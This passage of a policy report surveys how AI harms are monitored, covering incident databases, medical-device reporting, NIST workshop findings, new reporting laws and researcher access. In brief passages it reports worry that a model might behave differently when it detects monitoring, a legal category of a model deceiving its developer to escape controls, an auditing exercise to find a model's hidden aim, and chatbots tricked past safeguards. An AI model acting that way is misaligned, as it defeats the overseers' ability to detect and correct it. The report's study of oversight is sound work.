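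The published results cover only the free and individual paid versions of Claude.ai. They exclude use by businesses and the software that other companies build on Claude, where many agents run. Anthropic includes some of this traffic in its safety investigations but did not publish those results. Some organisations have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, so no later analysis can include them.

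Outsiders can try the method on public data, but they can't check the results for Claude. When the team ran Clio on WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, it found a large share of requests for Midjourney image prompts. Such requests were not among the main uses of Claude.ai. A public collection is therefore a poor substitute for the private records for estimating how common each use is.

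### Incident databases and the missing denominator

Incident databases are built from reports of harm. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that began in November 2020, accepts news stories and other reports from the public, and its editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. By October 2025 it had more than 1,200 incidents, including both actual harm and near misses, and 279 of them had been added that year, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

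The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies more on software. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches the news for articles that seem to describe harm from AI and groups those about the same event. It also counts hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each incident database uses its own criteria, so comparing their totals directly or adding them up would be misleading.

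A rising total in either one does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous, because the total depends on three things:

recorded incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose a database records 100 incidents one year and 150 the next. If people used AI three times as much in the second year and journalists reported the same share of harms, harm per use fell by half. If use stayed the same but the share of harms that reached the database rose from 1% to 2%, harm per use fell by a quarter. If neither changed, harm per use rose by half. Readers can't tell from the database which of these happened, because it contains only the number of recorded incidents.

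A count of incidents is a poor measure of the amount of harm, since one entry may cover one person or thousands. In one case Hoffmann describes, the British government cancelled thousands of visas because a testing company's voice-recognition software had flagged applicants for possible cheating in an English test. A count can give this case the same weight as a chatbot's offensive reply.

The share of harms recorded probably varies a great deal too. Hoffmann points out that the AI Incident Database depends on journalists and so contains too many attention-grabbing cases. Someone also has to notice a harm before it can be recorded, and nobody did at the time in the Medicare case. Gradual harms, such as pupils learning less because they rely on a chatbot, may never produce an event to report.

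### How recorded harms came about

Incident reports are more useful for finding out how harm happens, because even one well-documented case proves that something is possible. Hoffmann identified six ways, which she calls mechanisms, by studying more than 200 incidents in detail:

- **Harm by design:** someone builds a system to do harm, such as an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people.
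- **Misuse:** someone uses a system for harm against its developer's wishes, as when criminals had ChatGPT help to write malware.
- **Attack:** someone interferes with a system, for example by tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards.
- **AI failure:** the system makes an error or gives biased results. At least eleven incidents involve a wrongful arrest after faulty facial recognition.
- **Failure of human oversight:** people who are supposed to catch the system's errors don't.
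- **Integration harm:** the system works as intended but does harm because of where or how an organisation uses it.

The visa case shows how badly human oversight can fail. The software flagged 97% of the test recordings as suspicious, which should have made people doubt it. The company declared a result invalid only if two members of staff agreed, yet they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The staff probably trusted the software too much, though Hoffmann could not establish what training they had.

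Hoffmann checked whether the six mechanisms also fitted other cases by applying them to a random sample of 200 incidents from the database. AI failure contributed to 89 of them (44.5%), more than any other mechanism. In another 48, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to cause harm, because outsiders rarely know which model was involved. That detail matters because the two call for different remedies.

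With a sample of this size, the true share of AI failures in the whole database is probably between 38% and 51%. That range applies only to the database. If journalists are more interested in a car that crashes than in a scheduling program that gives shop workers unpredictable hours, the database will overstate how common AI failure is relative to integration harm.

Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm is only weakly connected to a model's capability, because many of the incidents involve simple systems built for one purpose. These incidents show that simple systems can do serious harm. But to test whether risk depends on capability, she would need to compare rates of harm, which requires knowing how much people used each kind of system. Simple systems may account for many incidents only because organisations have used them widely and for longer. The most capable models may also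 be involved in more incidents now than when she took her sample.

Researchers can detect some harms only by comparing cases. Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire, in 2016. A later evaluation found that it led to about 70 police dispatches a day, and that officers responded more slowly to emergency calls because they were busy with these alerts. Nobody waiting for the police could have known that the system caused the delay. The researchers found the effect in police records, which include both calls that went well and calls that went badly.

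### The longer record of medical devices

Medicine has a longer history of official reporting. In the United States, medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries their devices may have caused, and the agency publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

Even so, evidence about AI devices after approval is thin. In the review by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues that Konrad and colleagues cite, 9.0% of the FDA's public documents on devices approved between 1995 and 2023 included a prospective study after release. Only 46.1% gave detailed results of performance tests, and 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in those tests. The FDA publishes these documents when it makes its decision, so manufacturers of the other devices may have started studies later. But a hospital choosing a device usually could not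 learn from the document how anyone planned to check it in use.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices that the FDA cleared up to July 2023. Of these, 5.2% had reports of harm or malfunction after release, and 5.8% were recalled. Both rates are lower than those for other devices that went through the same approval process. AI devices may be safer, or the rates may be lower because many of the devices were new and few hospitals had used them for long. Their failures may also be harder to recognise. If the software and the doctor both miss a tumour, neither the doctor nor the patient may know there is anything to report.

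A legal duty to report incidents doesn't guarantee useful evidence. The authority also has to ask for the right details and collect figures on use. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports in the MAUDE database on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Many entries were incomplete, vague or wrong, and some fields were completely empty. None described the data the developer had used to train and test the device, although that data may cause a device that works well on one group of patients to fail on another. The database also doesn't record how many patients each device examined.

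### What makes monitoring difficult

The most systematic account of these problems is the 2026 report by Rao and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers, then sorted the material from both into six categories of monitoring.

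Two of these categories are functionality monitoring and operational monitoring, and Anthropic's server faults fell between them. A common obstacle to monitoring functionality was the lack of correct answers to compare a system's output with, because in real use nobody may know the right answer until much later, if at all. An obstacle to operational monitoring is that the records of a single request may be scattered over many machines.

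Human factors monitoring looks at how people and systems affect each other. It came up more in the workshops than in the papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected it. Most people ignore pop-up surveys, and those who answer tend to be unhappy, so a company that relies on these surveys gets unrepresentative feedback. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse. Experts worried that a model might behave differently when it detected the monitoring.

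Compliance monitoring checks whether a system follows laws and other rules, which vary by place and keep changing. The last category covers large-scale effects on society. These are hard to see in incident reports because the harm may be spread so thinly over thousands of people that none of them notices it. They are especially hard to trace when anyone can download the model, since the developer may not know who is using it.

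Some obstacles affected every kind of monitoring. Agreed standards and qualified staff were scarce, and checking long agent tasks was expensive. Companies also had little reason to report incidents that would make them look bad. One participant complained that incidents were "so dependent on news coverage". NIST's summary of the findings, *New Report*, lists open questions, including how often to monitor and how to combine automatic and human checks.

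The study surveys opinion, so it doesn't measure how common or serious these obstacles are. A topic may have come up often because many people faced the problem or because a few participants felt strongly about it. The workshops took place about a year before the agent incidents of 2026, so participants could not draw on those incidents.

### Legal duties to monitor and report

New laws could fill some of the gaps by making companies report incidents that journalists don't hear about. The main ones were at different stages in December 2026:

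| Law | Main duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents to national authorities | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
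| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The postponed EU rules cover uses such as hiring and credit decisions, as well as AI in products like medical devices. They affect far more organisations than the rules already in force, which apply to a small number of developers. Older laws, including those on medical devices, apply in the meantime.

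What a company has to report depends heavily on the definition of a serious incident. The EU counts an incident as serious if it leads, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could qualify if investigators established that the chatbot had contributed.

California's definition is narrower. It covers loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion. Lastly, it covers a model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls, if this markedly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. GPT-4o's flattery and Anthropic's server faults would not count.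 The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if it met the conditions on deception. Developers must tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is unusual because most rules apply only once a model is on sale. Starting in July 2027, a separate California law will require companies that run companion chatbots to report how often they referred users to crisis services. Without the number of users in distress, readers can't tell whether a rise in referrals means that more people needed help or that the chatbot had become better at offering it.

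None of these laws required a regulator to publish incident reports or totals before the end of 2026. California's emergency office must produce an anonymised summary every year, beginning on 1 January 2027. Until then, the public must rely mainly on company disclosures, journalists' findings and the few outside investigations that companies allow.

### Access for outsiders

Researchers could answer many of the questions in this field if companies let them use their records. They could choose which behaviours to count, instead of accepting a company's list, and test whether the company's automatic graders miss cases. They could also find out how many conversations similar to the one in an incident ended without harm. Companies have some incentive not to search their records thoroughly, since they may find embarrassing results that a competitor who never searched doesn't have to explain.

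Two cases suggest that access helps people find problems in a system. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams looked for a hidden aim in a model. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Hoffmann's report describes an algorithm that decided how many hours of home care disabled people in Arkansas would receive. Many complained after their hours were cut although their health had not changed. Neither the state agency nor the company that supplied the software found the cause until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the algorithm. It had handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy wrongly, and the errors affected more than 19% of the people in the programme.

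The main objection to sharing usage records is privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and work, and even with names removed, the time of a conversation and a few details of what somebody did can be enough to identify them. Companies often cannot legally share these records without the user's consent, and their contracts with business customers may also forbid it. Reporting only on large groups of conversations, as Clio does, reduces the risk but hides the rare cases that safety researchers most want to see.

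Attackers could also use a detailed account of what a company's monitors catch to work out what the monitors miss, which is why Anthropic keeps the number of groups in Clio secret. Hackers could steal records that leave the company. Companies also worry that competitors could learn from usage figures who their customers are and what those customers want.

These objections are much stronger against handing over transcripts than against publishing totals. A company could report how many conversations or agent tasks a system handled in the month of an incident without exposing any user, though the figure might help competitors. For questions that require transcripts, approved researchers could run their analysis on the company's computers and take away only the results, after a check for private information. They would need to choose the questions and the sample themselves, or they would only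 repeat the company's study. To learn what happened to people after they closed the chat, they would also have to ask users for permission to follow them over time, as medical researchers do with patients.
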